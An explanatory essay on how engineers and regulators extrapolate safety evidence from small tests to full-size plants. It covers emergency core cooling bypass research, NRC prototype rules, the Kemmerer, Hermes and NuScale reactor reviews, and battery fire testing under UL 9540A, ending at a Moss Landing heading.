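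Engineers use a computer program to relate small tests to a large plant, and rarely just multiply a measured temperature by a ratio. They use separate-effects tests to check the program's formula for each process, use integral tests to check that the formulas work together, and then run the program for the full-size plant. The result therefore depends on whether the program handles the change in scale correctly. *Scaling of complex phenomena in system thermal hydraulics* extrapolated from tests of the same accident at different sizes, and relied on a program on the condition that its ability to scale had first been demonstrated. The history of emergency cooling shows how much that condition matters.

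### The water that missed the core

With the containment in doubt, emergency cooling had become the main protection for large reactors. ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts a 1957 estimate that a loss of coolant could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if both emergency cooling and containment failed.

Semiscale, in Idaho, was a simulator with an electrically heated nine-inch core and a single coolant loop. In tests that INL's *Proving the Principle* dates to between November 1970 and March 1971, engineers heated the core, let the water escape through a simulated break and injected emergency water. Steam pressure held back the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it left through the break without reaching the core. According to INL's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests*, in some cases none reached the core. Engineers had to lower the assumed safety margins.

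This result could mean that emergency cooling might fail in real plants, or that a nine-inch core with one loop was too crude a model to show whether it would. Nobody had the evidence to decide between the two. The Atomic Energy Commission issued interim criteria in June 1971 and held public hearings from January 1972 until the summer of 1973. The resulting rule took effect in January 1974.

The rule set five criteria for emergency core cooling. The cladding could not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C), and no more than 17 percent of its thickness could oxidise. Hydrogen from the cladding reacting with water or steam had to stay below 1 percent of the maximum possible amount. The core had to keep a shape that water could cool, and cooling had to continue for the long term. Appendix K prescribed how to calculate all this, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Applicants had to take decay heat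 as 1.2 times the standard value and treat all emergency water injected during the bypass period as lost.

Boyack and colleagues cite a study in which removing five of the pessimistic assumptions, one after another, lowered the calculated peak temperature during refilling by about 700°F. The regulators had added a margin to allow for the doubt about scale without resolving it, and that margin left utilities less freedom in how they designed fuel and how much power they drew from it.

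### Two formulas that agreed only on small vessels

Meanwhile, researchers at Creare, a company in New Hampshire, and at Battelle's laboratory in Columbus, Ohio, measured bypass in model vessels between 152 and 892 millimetres across. A full-size downcomer is more than four metres across. They wanted to know how fast the steam has to rise to keep all the water out. Two dimensionless groups were candidates:

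j* = v√ρₛ / √(gD(ρ_w − ρₛ))

K* = v√ρₛ / (gσ(ρ_w − ρₛ))^(1/4)

Here v is the average upward speed of the steam, ρₛ and ρ_w are the densities of steam and water, D is a length that grows with the vessel, and σ is the surface tension of the water. If j* governs the process, the critical speed grows with the square root of the vessel's size. Creare's largest model had 0.18 times the diameter of the full-size vessel that engineers later built, so steam would have to rise about 2.3 times as fast in the full-size vessel to keep the water out. If K* governs the process, the critical speed does not depend on the vessel's size, and steam at the speed that emptied the model's downcomer would empty the reactor's too.

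In *Progress on ECC Bypass Scaling*, Rothe, Crowley and Block (1978) used j* to correlate nearly all the existing data. In small facilities, complete bypass began at a j* of about 0.4. But they called the methods for extrapolating to full scale "equivocal". The effect of diameter is known to fade out in wide pipes, and it might also have done so in a large vessel. The NRC chose K*, which was more pessimistic than j*. More small tests would not have settled which was right, because the two disagreed at scales beyond the range of those tests.

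### The full-size test

Germany, Japan and the United States then began a joint programme that became the largest in reactor safety research up to that time, lasting about 15 years and costing about $500 million. *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program* (Damerell and Simons, 1993) reports that its founders first considered a single full-scale facility but found it too expensive and technically impractical, so they divided the work. Germany built the Upper Plenum Test Facility (UPTF), a full-size vessel with four loops modelled on a 1,300-megawatt plant, in which injected steam and water simulated the core. Japan built two smaller facilities with electrically heated cores. The United States supplied instruments and the computer program, TRAC.

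In the UPTF, most of the water injected next to the broken pipe went straight out of it, as in the small tests, but water from the two loops farther away fell down the other side of the downcomer and filled the bottom of the vessel. At steam flows between about 100 and 320 kilograms a second, nearly all of the water from the far loops reached the bottom of the vessel, and none from the near loop did.

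In July 1990, Eric Beckjord, the NRC's director of research, reported in *Research Information Letter No. 166* that water began to collect in the vessel during the blowdown, while the pressure was still 8 to 11 bar. It collected at about 90 percent of the injection rate, counting steam that condensed into it. In one series of tests with steady steam flow, the K* formula from Creare's largest model would have predicted no delivery, and the j* formula about a tenth of what arrived. So j* was the better guide to the effect of size, but both formulas averaged over a ring in which water was falling on one side and steam was rising on the other. Semiscale had only one loop, so water could not enter on the far side of the ring.

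Damerell and Simons estimate that the early refilling shortens the time the core goes without cooling by about ten seconds and lowers the cladding temperature at the end of that period by about 100°C. Later in the accident, however, steam carries some water out of the downcomer and the hot walls boil some more, which lowers the level by up to a metre. Safety analyses had usually assumed a full downcomer, and so underestimated the temperature by about 15°C.

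The smaller facilities gave mixed results. The larger of them, Japan's Cylindrical Core Test Facility, had 1/21 of the reactor's volume. It showed no difference between the loops, and no refilling until the vessel had lost almost all its pressure. Results from LOFT, which was smaller, tended to match those from the UPTF. LOFT's result means that the width of the ring, which may give water and steam room to keep apart, cannot be the whole explanation. The facilities' scale labels are also not directly comparable. Creare's "1/5-scale" vessel was narrower than the "1/21-scale" Japanese one, because the first label refers to length and the second to volume.

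Even the full-size UPTF tests needed a scaling argument. Beckjord noted that a real vessel's wall releases three to five times as much heat as the UPTF's, which would slightly increase bypass. But real plants inject 700 to 970 kilograms of water per second in each loop, compared with 500 in the tests, which would reduce bypass. Beckjord judged that the two effects roughly cancel.

### Realistic calculation with stated uncertainty

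In August 1988, the NRC approved a new rule. Applicants could keep using Appendix K, or they could calculate the accident realistically if they worked out the uncertainty and included it when comparing the result with the limits, which stayed the same.

To show that this was feasible, the NRC and its contractors developed the Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU) method. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (NRC, 1989) sets out all fourteen steps. Analysts specify the accident and the plant, rank the phenomena by importance, freeze the version of the computer program and check that it can represent the important phenomena. They compare its results with tests of several sizes to find its errors and how those errors change with scale. Finally, they vary the uncertain inputs in calculations for the full plant and combine the effects.

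In the demonstration, Boyack and colleagues fitted simple formulas to 184 points calculated with TRAC and sampled them 50,000 times to find a temperature that the cladding would stay below in 95 percent of cases. Then they added corrections for known faults. For the last and highest of the temperature peaks, the sum was:

| Contribution | °F |
|---|---|
| 95 percent value from the combined calculations | 1,336 |
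| Hottest fuel channel, not modelled separately | −14 |
| Dissolved gas, missing from the program | +18 |
| A heat-transfer formula that the program applied wrongly | +160 |
| Steam binding at full scale | +106 |
| Bypass at full scale | −34 |
| Total | 1,572 |

That left a margin of 628°F below the limit. Bypass, which had done much to bring about the hearings, accounted for only 34°F, although that figure is a correction to TRAC, not to Appendix K.

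The bypass correction also came from the discovery that TRAC predicted too much water getting through in small facilities and too little in the full-size UPTF. Adjusting the program to fit the small tests better would have made its prediction for the reactor worse. In one UPTF run, 47 percent of the water reached the bottom of the vessel, while the version of TRAC used in the demonstration predicted 24 percent. A later version predicted about 47 percent, but only when the modellers divided the downcomer into eight sectors instead of four.

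In 2005, the NRC extended the approach from large breaks to other accidents and disturbances in Regulatory Guide 1.203. The guide describes a twenty-step process that the NRC's staff will accept, though applicants may propose another. The steps include a scaling analysis and an evaluation of the distortions found. A companion document, the NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005), describes what staff reviewers should look for.

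### Where the method stops working

A dimensionless group can contain only quantities that somebody has put into an equation. For reactors, the basic equations are reliable because mass, energy and momentum balance at any size. The approximate formulas that supply whatever the balances leave unknown, such as how strongly steam drags on water, are less reliable. These formulas, called closure relationships in the NRC's review document, are often fitted to measurements and valid over a much narrower range. The dispute over j* and K* was about one of these formulas.

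The list of phenomena also has to be complete. A review by OECD/NEA (2016) includes phenomena that nobody has modelled among the limits of computer programs for scaling. The CSAU demonstration could allow 18°F for dissolved gas only because somebody knew that TRAC left it out. By the mid-1970s, experiments and calculations had suggested that the effects of sideways flow in the downcomer could matter, and researchers knew that none of their facilities was large enough to settle the question. Together, these were enough to justify a full-size experiment on that one process.

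Showing that a small test stands for a large plant requires governing equations. With them, an engineer can predict that water in a quarter-height model should move at half the speed it would in the full-size plant, and a test can disprove that prediction. A series of AI models of increasing size is closer to Creare's vessels, because in both cases there is a trend across sizes but no agreed formula for extending it.

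### What to ask the applicant for

The NRC's review document requires several of the items below, and the history of bypass suggests the rest:

1. The ranking table, with reasons for the low ranks as well as the high ones.
2. A check that each facility's ratios for height, area, volume, power and time agree with one another.
3. The important groups for the plant and for each facility side by side. The applicant should state what counts as a distortion, and whether each one makes the test look safer or more dangerous than the plant.
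4. For every fitted formula, the range of sizes and conditions behind it.
5. Separate-effects tests of the phenomena that rank highest, and integral tests of how they interact, at more than one size if possible.
6. Predictions from a frozen version of the program for all the important measurements, not only the peak temperature, because two errors can cancel in a single number.
7. A total uncertainty smaller than the margin, with a separate allowance for anything the program leaves out.

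If two formulas fit all the small tests but give different predictions at full size, the reviewer can accept the more pessimistic one, as the NRC did with K*, or ask for a larger test of that process. The reviewer should not accept another small test in the range where the formulas already agree.

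## Deciding whether a reactor needs a full-size prototype

The German vessel that settled the argument about emergency water was full-size but contained no nuclear fuel. Somebody has to build the reactor to see how the fuel, coolant and safety systems interact at full size. The US rule on novel designs, 10 CFR 50.43(e), gives a developer two ways to prove that a reactor is safe. The developer can assemble evidence from analysis, smaller tests and experience, or test a prototype plant, which the NRC defines as similar to the first standard plant in features and size.

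### What section 50.43(e) requires

The rule covers designs that differ significantly from the light-water reactors (those cooled by ordinary water) licensed before 1997. It also covers any design that relies on "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" for safety. A passive system works without pumps or outside power, for example by letting warm coolant rise and cool coolant sink. According to the text in eCFR's *Additional standards and provisions affecting class 103 licenses and certifications*, an applicant who relies on evidence instead of a prototype has to satisfy three clauses:

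- Analysis, appropriate test programs, experience or a combination of them must demonstrate the performance of each safety feature.
- The same kinds of evidence must show that the effects of the safety features on one another are acceptable.
- There must be sufficient data on the safety features to check the computer programs used in the safety analysis. The data must cover a sufficient range of normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents, including an equilibrium core, which is one that has been refuelled often enough for its mix of fresh and used fuel to settle into a pattern.

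Alternatively, an applicant can rely on acceptable tests of a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. The NRC may then impose extra requirements on the prototype's site, safety features or operation to protect the public and plant staff during testing.

The clause on data matters most in a scale-up. An applicant may use analysis alone to show that a feature works, but only if there are measurements good enough to check the analysis. The rule sets no scale-up ratio above which a prototype is required, and leaves the NRC to judge what is sufficient.

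The rule singles out only prototypes for additional safeguards. If a developer persuades the NRC that its evidence is enough, the rule does not single out its first plant, even though that plant is just as new as a prototype would have been. Much of the dispute about new reactors is about this difference.

### The newer wording in Part 53

Since April 2026, developers have been able to apply instead under Part 53, an optional set of rules written for reactors of any type. Its counterpart to section 50.43(e) is section 53.440(a)(1) (eCFR, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, 2026).

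| | Section 50.43(e) | Section 53.440(a)(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Designs covered | Those unlike older light-water reactors, or with innovative safety features | All plants licensed under Part 53 |
| Means of proof | Analysis, tests, experience or a mix; alternatively, a prototype plant | Analysis, tests, prototype testing, operating experience or a mix |
| Conditions to cover | Normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents, including an equilibrium core | The range of conditions over the plant's lifetime |
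| Checking computer programs | Sufficient data on the safety features | Covered in section 53.450(d), which requires programs qualified for the conditions of use |
| Extra protection during prototype tests | The NRC may require it | Not mentioned in this paragraph |

Under Part 53, an applicant can combine prototype testing with other kinds of evidence. A developer could use a prototype to test the one feature it cannot otherwise prove and use calculations for the rest. The newer wording is also stricter in one respect, because lifetime conditions include ageing, which a short test programme can easily miss.

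### Two rule changes in 2026

In October 2026, the NRC made it easier for applicants to use evidence from reactors that other federal departments have approved. The Department of Energy (DOE) and the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, can authorise demonstration reactors without an NRC licence. The NRC's final rule adds a paragraph (f) to section 50.43, which lets a commercial applicant cite such an authorisation to help meet paragraph (e). The applicant must explain how the earlier approval satisfies the NRC's requirements and address any change in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions.

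In April, the NRC (2026) proposed listing a government-tested design as a third option, alongside evidence and a prototype. That wording could have let an applicant argue that a successful demonstration was enough without "sufficient data" for the larger plant. Under paragraph (f) of the final rule, the demonstration is a means of meeting the existing standard. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the agency received 136 comments and responded by clarifying that applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement.

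Before the rule existed, scientists and former regulators warned about the policy behind it, an agreement under which the NRC would look only at new risks in designs that the DOE had approved (Camacho, 2025, *Nuclear regulator signs on to streamlined reactor licensing*). The agreement's effect on a scale-up depends on whether reviewers treat greater size as a new risk. If a 10-megawatt demonstration is used as evidence for a 300-megawatt plant, reviewers have to reopen nearly every question about heat removal.

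The July proposal on "data-backed thresholds", NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, is broader. It would add definitions of accidents inside and beyond the design basis, which is the set of events a plant must be built to withstand. Draft guidance would use numerical thresholds to sort accidents into those categories, so that credible accidents get the strictest analysis. The agency's summary of the major provisions includes no change to section 50.43(e), but the proposal could still affect it indirectly. That section requires data on "specified accident sequences", and an applicant might need less of it if fewer rare accidents fell within the design basis.

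Another provision would let plant owners change some calculation methods without NRC review, as long as they follow an approved programme for checking them. Engineers use those methods to apply small-test results to a large plant, so the quality of the checking programme would matter a great deal. POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a 553-page package of 17 measures. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

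### Kemmerer and its scale-up ratios

TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, is the main current test of how the NRC applies section 50.43(e). Its Natrium reactor uses liquid sodium as coolant and a metal alloy as fuel. A tank of molten salt stores heat so the plant can temporarily raise its output when demand peaks. TerraPower applied for a construction permit in March 2024. On 4 March 2026, the NRC (2026) authorised its staff to issue the permit, the first in more than 40 years for a reactor not cooled by ordinary water.

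The NRC gives the plant's normal output as 345 megawatts of electricity, with a peak of 500. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application*, a November 2025 letter, gives 336 megawatts of electricity and 840 megawatts of heat. Heat output is the better basis for comparison because the safety systems have to control and remove that heat.

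Most of the relevant American experience comes from two government reactors. Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) ran in Idaho from 1964 to 1994 and produced up to 62.5 megawatts of heat. The Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF), in Washington State, produced up to 400 megawatts and operated at power until 1992.

| Evidence | Heat output (megawatts) | Kemmerer's output divided by it |
|---|---|---|
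| EBR-II at full power | 62.5 | 13.4 |
| FFTF at half power, the highest starting point for its tests of lost coolant flow without shutdown | 200 | 4.2 |
| FFTF at full power | 400 | 2.1 |

Russia's sodium-cooled BN-800, which the National Academies list at 880 megawatts of electricity, is two and a half times as large as Kemmerer, so Kemmerer is not a scale-up by output. But the BN-800 uses oxide fuel, which behaves differently in an accident from Kemmerer's metal fuel. Kemmerer is new in combining metal fuel, passive cooling and a different kind of containment at this size.

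### What the smaller reactors showed

The best-known evidence comes from two tests at the EBR-II reactor on 3 April 1986. With the reactor at full power, the operators kept the automatic shutdown system from acting and cut power to the main coolant pumps. The sodium heated up, and the core and its supports expanded. More neutrons then escaped instead of splitting atoms, so the reactor's power fell. That afternoon, the operators repeated the experiment, but this time they stopped removing heat from the sodium pool. In both tests, the power fell without the use of control rods, and the reactor was not damaged.

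Metal fuel helps because it conducts heat well, so it runs only a little hotter than the sodium around it. When a reactor's power falls, the fuel cools, which tends to push the power up again. This effect is stronger in oxide fuel, which starts much hotter and so cools more.

In 1986, the FFTF team also stopped the coolant flow without shutting the reactor down, but they began at no more than half power and had fitted the core with gas-filled tubes. When the pumps stopped, the gas expanded and let more neutrons escape. The feedback that the advisory committee describes for Kemmerer comes from the fuel and the core's supports, so these tests support the general idea better than they support Kemmerer's design.

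How well the old results carry over depends on which part of the plant they concern. They carry over best for single fuel rods, because a larger core can contain more rods instead of thicker ones. EBR-II and the FFTF provided data on many thousands of metal-fuel rods. The fuel column was only about 34 centimetres high in EBR-II's rods, but about 91 centimetres high in the metal-fuel rods tested in the FFTF. TerraPower sent the NRC its plan for qualifying Natrium's fuel (TerraPower, 2023). In June 2024, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards concluded that a comparison with the historical data gave confidence that the margin was adequate.

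The NRC took a less favourable view of another sodium-cooled design, the ARC-100. Several of its fuel dimensions and exposures differed substantially from those in EBR-II and the FFTF. The developer used simulations to argue that the differences mattered little, but the simulations relied on material properties from the same two reactors, so they could not provide independent evidence about conditions beyond the range of that data. The NRC found that this reliance increased the uncertainty.

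The core as a whole is harder to scale than a rod. If Kemmerer's core had the same shape and power density as EBR-II's, it would be 2.4 times as long in every direction and have 42 percent as much surface per cubic metre. A smaller share of its neutrons would escape, and escaping neutrons helped shut EBR-II down. In a large sodium-cooled core, boiling can raise the power, because sodium vapour slows neutrons less than liquid sodium does. TerraPower's fuel, which has no added plutonium, reduces this effect, and the designers can change the core's shape, but EBR-II's result does not automatically apply to Kemmerer.

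TerraPower's predictions for Kemmerer differ from what happened at EBR-II in 1986. According to the advisory committee, the company's preliminary analyses suggest that some fuel rods could fail if the pumps lost power and the reactor did not shut down. The natural feedback should still prevent the sodium from boiling and the fuel from melting. The claim for Kemmerer is therefore that a similar mechanism will keep a similar accident within limits, which is weaker than claiming that the plant will do what EBR-II did.

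Removing heat after shutdown raises the square-cube problem again. A few hours after shutdown, when the fuel still produces about 1 percent of full power, Kemmerer would have to remove about 8.4 megawatts of heat, compared with 0.6 at EBR-II. One of Kemmerer's passive systems uses air to carry heat away from outside the reactor vessel. EBR-II used coolers inside its sodium pool, so it provides little direct evidence about heat crossing the gap between Kemmerer's reactor vessel and the surrounding guard vessel.

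### What the permit left for later

A construction permit allows a company to build before it has finished the design. To run the plant, the company needs an operating licence, which requires a second application and review. Section 50.43(e) applies to the operating licence but not to the construction permit, as the NRC staff noted in *Research and Development*, a draft chapter of their safety evaluation for Kemmerer.

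At the permit stage, the applicant must identify the safety equipment that still needs research and describe a programme reasonably designed to answer the open questions. The schedule must show that these questions will be answered by the latest date given for completing construction. The staff also looked for "a clear path" to meeting section 50.43(e) later. It reviewed the applicant's plan, preliminary analyses and approved methods, such as TerraPower's method for calculating certain accidents inside the vessel. In December 2025, the NRC (2025) announced that the final evaluation had found no safety reason to refuse the permit.

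The advisory committee agreed, but its list of unfinished work is long. The committee expected the operating licence application to contain:

- checks of the computer models for natural circulation and for heat flowing from the core to the outside air, and a way to keep the long air passages open
- analyses of sudden increases in power, including the withdrawal of more than one control rod
- an analysis of both main pumps seizing at once, instead of slowing down gradually as they did in the EBR-II test
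- more detail on how sodium fires would spread and how the plant would contain them
- further work on the heat exchanger between the sodium and the molten salt, which the committee called "one of the least mature elements of the plant"
- the uncertainties and margins in the main calculations, which the preliminary safety report did not discuss

The containment is the most contentious item. Older sodium-cooled designs had a low-leakage structure meant to hold in radioactive material after a severe accident. Natrium instead relies on several barriers, which TerraPower calls a functional containment. It allows higher leak rates than earlier designs, and some of the outer barriers do not carry the strictest safety classification. TerraPower argues that the plant can rely on this containment because sodium boils at a high temperature, the reactor runs near atmospheric pressure, and a violent rearrangement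 of the core is not credible.

The method TerraPower used sets no dose limit for accidents expected less often than once in two million years, although the applicant must still check whether slightly worse conditions would have far worse results. EBR-II and the FFTF together ran for about 40 years without such an accident, which gives a 95 percent upper bound on its frequency of about once in 13 years. That is about 150,000 times the threshold, and no prototype could run long enough to close the gap. The claim that an accident is this rare therefore has to rest on the physics and on estimates of how often separate safeguards fail together.

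In June 2025, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had pointed to a related weakness. At about 700 °C, metal fuel and steel cladding that touch can form a mixture that melts, although neither would melt alone. The committee wrote that if this happened, uncertainty about the accident and the release of radioactive material would rise significantly. It left that problem to the operating licence as well.

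### Building a smaller reactor first

Kairos Power, a California company, chose to build an intermediate reactor between its laboratory tests and its commercial plant. Its design uses molten fluoride salt coolant and fuel particles sealed in ceramic layers. The company first ran electrically heated equipment without nuclear fuel. In December 2023, the NRC permitted it to build Hermes, a 35-megawatt test reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that will produce heat but no electricity.

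Kairos's planned commercial reactor would produce about 320 megawatts of heat, 9.1 times as much as Hermes. An intermediate reactor, Hermes 2, would split this increase into two smaller steps. In August 2025, Kairos, Google and the Tennessee Valley Authority announced that Hermes 2 would supply 50 megawatts of electricity, which would require about 114 megawatts of heat at the commercial design's efficiency. Hermes 2 would therefore produce about 3.3 times as much heat as Hermes, and the commercial reactor about 2.8 times as much as Hermes 2.

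Measurements from Hermes would help Kairos meet the data requirement in section 50.43(e), though the reactor is much too small to be a prototype plant in the NRC's sense. The public is exposed to a smaller reactor while the company learns how salt, fuel and structure behave together under radiation, which an electrically heated test cannot show. Kairos still has to argue that the results scale up to the commercial plant, and Hermes's planned life of four years is short for studying slow corrosion and ageing.

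### Approving a design with gaps

NuScale Power applied for a design certification for its small reactor using analysis and unfueled tests, including tests at the one-third-height facility at Oregon State University. A design certification is a rule that settles most safety questions in advance, so that each buyer does not have to reopen them. When the NRC certified the 50-megawatt version in January 2023, it left three matters unsettled: shielding in part of the plant, possible leakage through a gas-monitoring system, and the stability of the steam generator.

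In NuScale's steam generator, water boils inside long coiled tubes. A surge of water into one tube changes where boiling starts and how strongly the steam resists the flow. This change takes time to travel along the tube and can trigger the next surge, while neighbouring tubes surge at different times. These density-wave oscillations could wear or crack the tubes, which separate the reactor's coolant from the steam that goes to the turbine. The NRC did not accept that NuScale had shown the tubes would survive the oscillations, and required any company wanting to build the design to resolve the issue first.

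No company did, because customers turned to a 77-megawatt version. Its heat output is 250 megawatts, up 56 percent from 160. The increase changed the flow conditions, so NuScale had to address the oscillations again and submitted a method for predicting when they begin. The NRC staff approved the larger design in May 2025 after a new review, although nobody has yet run one of these steam generators in a working reactor.

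The advisory committee found another problem late in the first review. During some long accidents, steam would condense into water with little boron, which absorbs neutrons. If enough of this water flowed into the core, the chain reaction might restart. NuScale added holes inside the vessel to improve mixing, and in the larger version it added a supply of boron that dissolves during an accident. A full-size prototype might not have revealed the problem unless someone had thought to test such an accident for long enough.

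Certifying a design with exceptions is reasonable if the open issues can be resolved without changing the rest of the reactor, as is usually true of a wall's shielding. Steam-generator stability is harder to isolate, because a fix can alter the flow through the whole reactor. The exceptions were at least legally binding, since they were written into the rule, so no buyer could treat the issues as closed.

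### The prototype planned for PRISM

General Electric's PRISM, a sodium-cooled design with metal fuel, is the closest precedent for Kemmerer. Natrium is partly a GE-Hitachi technology, and the advisory committee noted that its earthquake protection generally follows PRISM's approach. Each module in the version the NRC reviewed in 1994 was designed to produce 471 megawatts of heat, and Kemmerer's reactor 1.8 times as much.

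General Electric planned to build one full-size PRISM module and test its safety before seeking certification. In its 1994 review, the NRC assumed that such a prototype would supply some of the missing evidence and found no obvious obstacle to licensing, but nobody built one. Regulators and designers once considered a full-size test sensible for this type of reactor, but that does not establish that the law requires one for TerraPower's Kemmerer plant. The review was preliminary, and the NRC never had to decide on a PRISM licence. TerraPower also has better computer programs than General Electric had, although the large-scale reactor data behind them come mostly from the same period.

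### Is Kemmerer a prototype under another name?

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that developers are using commercial plants as prototypes without the protection a prototype should have. In a 2021 report, *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better*, he urged the DOE to suspend its reactor demonstration programme until the NRC had decided whether the Natrium and Xe-100 designs needed full-scale prototype tests. After the NRC finished its safety review of Kemmerer in 2025, Lyman objected that if the functional containment later proved inadequate, adding a conventional one to a plant already under construction would be impractical.

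TerraPower's Wyoming plant is a prototype in the ordinary sense of the word. It is the first of its kind, and World Nuclear News' *Final safety evaluation completed for Wyoming advanced reactor* says it is meant to demonstrate the technology. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the DOE will pay half the cost, up to $2 billion, under a programme for demonstration reactors. Whether the plant is a prototype in the legal sense is still open, because TerraPower does not have to satisfy section 50.43(e) until it applies for the operating licence.

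The NRC and the developers answer that two-step licensing deals with this, because the permit does not approve the final design and the company builds at its own risk. This is legally correct, and the advisory committee's list shows that reviewers recorded what was missing. It is harder to know whether a regulator will refuse to license a finished plant. In 1984, an NRC licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly complete Byron plant in Illinois over the quality of construction work, but it reversed itself within the year after an appeal and further hearings. However, Byron was a conventional design, and inspectors could check its faults against known standards. At Kemmerer, the reviewers might have to reject billions of dollars of work because a calculation was too uncertain.

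Developers also point to large margins between the temperatures they expect and those at which fuel or steel would fail. The record does not yet support a firm figure for Kemmerer's margins. The advisory committee thought they might prove sufficient, but it asked TerraPower to quantify the margins and the uncertainties when it applies for an operating licence.

The evidence for passive safety is stronger. The 1986 tests showed that a sodium-cooled reactor can stay under control when its pumps stop and its control rods do not move. They did not show that an 840-megawatt core will respond well enough, or that the outside air will remove its heat. TerraPower can test parts of the cooling system at a large scale without fuel. But the NRC will have to rely on calculations of the core's response until the reactor starts. It can then require the operator to check those calculations at low power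 before going higher.

Designating Kemmerer as a prototype would not necessarily require a second reactor. Section 50.43(e) lets the NRC impose special requirements on a prototype during testing, and the rule does not prevent the plant from selling electricity later. Limits on power or operation can wait until the operating licence, but a different site or a stronger containment would have to be required earlier, and TerraPower has had its construction permit since March.

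## Testing battery installations by setting a unit on fire

A large battery installation consists of factory-made units, often the size of a shipping container, and a manufacturer can afford to destroy one. Unlike TerraPower, a battery developer can therefore test the real unit at full size before building the plant. The remaining scale-up is in the number and arrangement of units, where the main hazard is a fire that spreads between them.

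### From one cell to the next container

Battery cells sit in cases called modules, which slide into racks in an enclosure or a building. A cell in thermal runaway heats its neighbours by contact and vents hot, flammable gas, which heats them further when it burns. Tightly packed cells lose heat less easily than single ones, as the oven experiments showed. A burning module can ignite the others in its rack, and a burning enclosure can ignite the next one with its flames or radiant heat.

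If the gas does not ignite at once, it can collect inside the enclosure until a spark sets off an explosion. A battery with no visible flames may therefore be more dangerous to approach than one that is burning.

UL 9540A, a test method that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2017, examines how a battery fire spreads at four levels of increasing scale. The table combines the descriptions in UL Solutions' *UL 9540A Test Method for Battery Energy Storage Systems (BESS)* with a list of measurements from the Fire Safety Research Institute (2021).

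| Level | What testers look for |
|---|---|
| Cell | How runaway begins, what gas comes out and how flammable it is |
| Module | Whether runaway spreads from cell to cell, and how fast the module gives off heat and gas |
| Unit, usually one rack | Whether fire spreads between modules, and how hot nearby walls and neighbouring "target" units get |
| Installation | Whether fire protection works, whether flames come out, and whether the battery explodes or reignites |

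Until 2026, the method was a way of collecting data and had no overall pass mark. The criteria at each level determined only whether testers had to continue to the next. Schraiber and Schwalb explain in *Understanding UL 9540A, NFPA 855 and Large-Scale Fire Testing* that manufacturers designed products to meet the unit-level criteria and so avoided the installation-level test. Anthrathodiyil (2026) notes in *NFPA 855* that testing could end even earlier, once a module contained the fire, so many systems were never tested as complete units.

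This rewarded designs that keep a failure small, but left the best-performing products with the least evidence about large fires. Suppose three cells go into thermal runaway, no other cells follow, and the neighbouring unit never gets above 27 °C. The reviewer learns that a three-cell failure stays small, but not how far a unit should stand from one that burns completely.

The method also assumed that failures start inside a cell. *Large-Scale Fire Testing of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026), a fact sheet from the American Clean Power Association, the industry's trade group, cites failure rates between one cell in 10 million and one in 40 million. At those rates, a site with a million cells would have a roughly 2.5 to 10 percent chance of containing a cell that fails. But the fact sheet also cites a 2024 analysis by the Electric Power Research Institute, which found that most failures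 with a known cause began outside the cells and modules. Rainwater or leaking coolant, for example, can cause electrical arcs across many cells at once.

### McMicken: the gas that did not burn

The McMicken battery in Surprise, Arizona, was small by current standards, storing about 2 megawatt-hours in one walk-in container. On 19 April 2019, a single cell went into thermal runaway and triggered the fire suppression system. According to the *Moss Landing BESS Fire Report* (2025) from WECC, which oversees the reliability of the western grid, the system released its "clean agent", a chemical that puts out ordinary fires without water. The system worked as designed, but the runaway continued to spread from cell to cell.

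Flammable gas built up in the closed container. When firefighters opened the door about three hours later, the gas exploded and seriously injured four of them.

The utility's consultants, DNV GL, blamed the first failure on metallic lithium that had built up inside a cell, but LG Chem, which made the cells, says the evidence rules this out. A permit reviewer does not need to settle this dispute, because any cell failure that spread in the same way could have filled the container with gas.

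Nobody had tested McMicken's design for the spread of a large fire. WECC says such testing was not standard practice when the utility installed the system. In the summer of 2020, the Fire Safety Research Institute ran three installation-level tests, using a mock-up of one burning unit and two target units in a shipping container. According to Firehouse's *Research Corner*, a clean agent neither stopped the thermal runaway nor removed the explosion hazard. Water sprayed from the ceiling kept the runaway to one rack but did little to put out the fire there. An installation-level test, the top level of UL 9540A, could therefore have revealed McMicken's weakness with only three units.

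### The Victorian Big Battery: fire in a strong wind

The Victorian Big Battery, near Geelong in Australia, stores about 450 megawatt-hours in 212 container-sized Tesla Megapacks, which stand outdoors. On 30 July 2021, while contractors were still commissioning it, one Megapack caught fire and ignited the one next to it, and both burned out.

Energy Safe Victoria's *Statement of Technical Findings* (2021) concludes that the fire most likely began when a coolant leak short-circuited an electronic component and set it alight. The heat then sent a neighbouring battery compartment into thermal runaway. The Megapack had run for 13 hours before someone switched it off with a key lock because it was no longer needed for commissioning. This also shut down the cooling, the monitoring and the protection system that could have disconnected the faulty battery. New units took 24 hours to connect fully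 to the control system, so the control room received no alarm.

Energy Safe Victoria's findings do not establish why the second unit burned. The regulator required Tesla to explain that later, and mentioned only that designers were trying to prevent such spread "under Victorian climatic conditions". In January 2022, investigators from Fisher Engineering and the Energy Safety Response Group reported that winds of 20 to 30 knots had pushed flames from the first Megapack onto the roof of the second. The wind was two to three times the UL 9540A limit for outdoor tests, which was 12 miles per hour, or about 10 knots.

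A gap that protects the neighbouring unit on a calm day may fail in a strong wind. As a crude estimate, hot gas rising at 10 metres per second takes 0.3 seconds to climb 3 metres. In that time, a 12-mile-per-hour wind carries it about 1.6 metres sideways, and a 30-knot wind carries it about 4.6 metres.

### Moss Landing: thousands of racks in one hall

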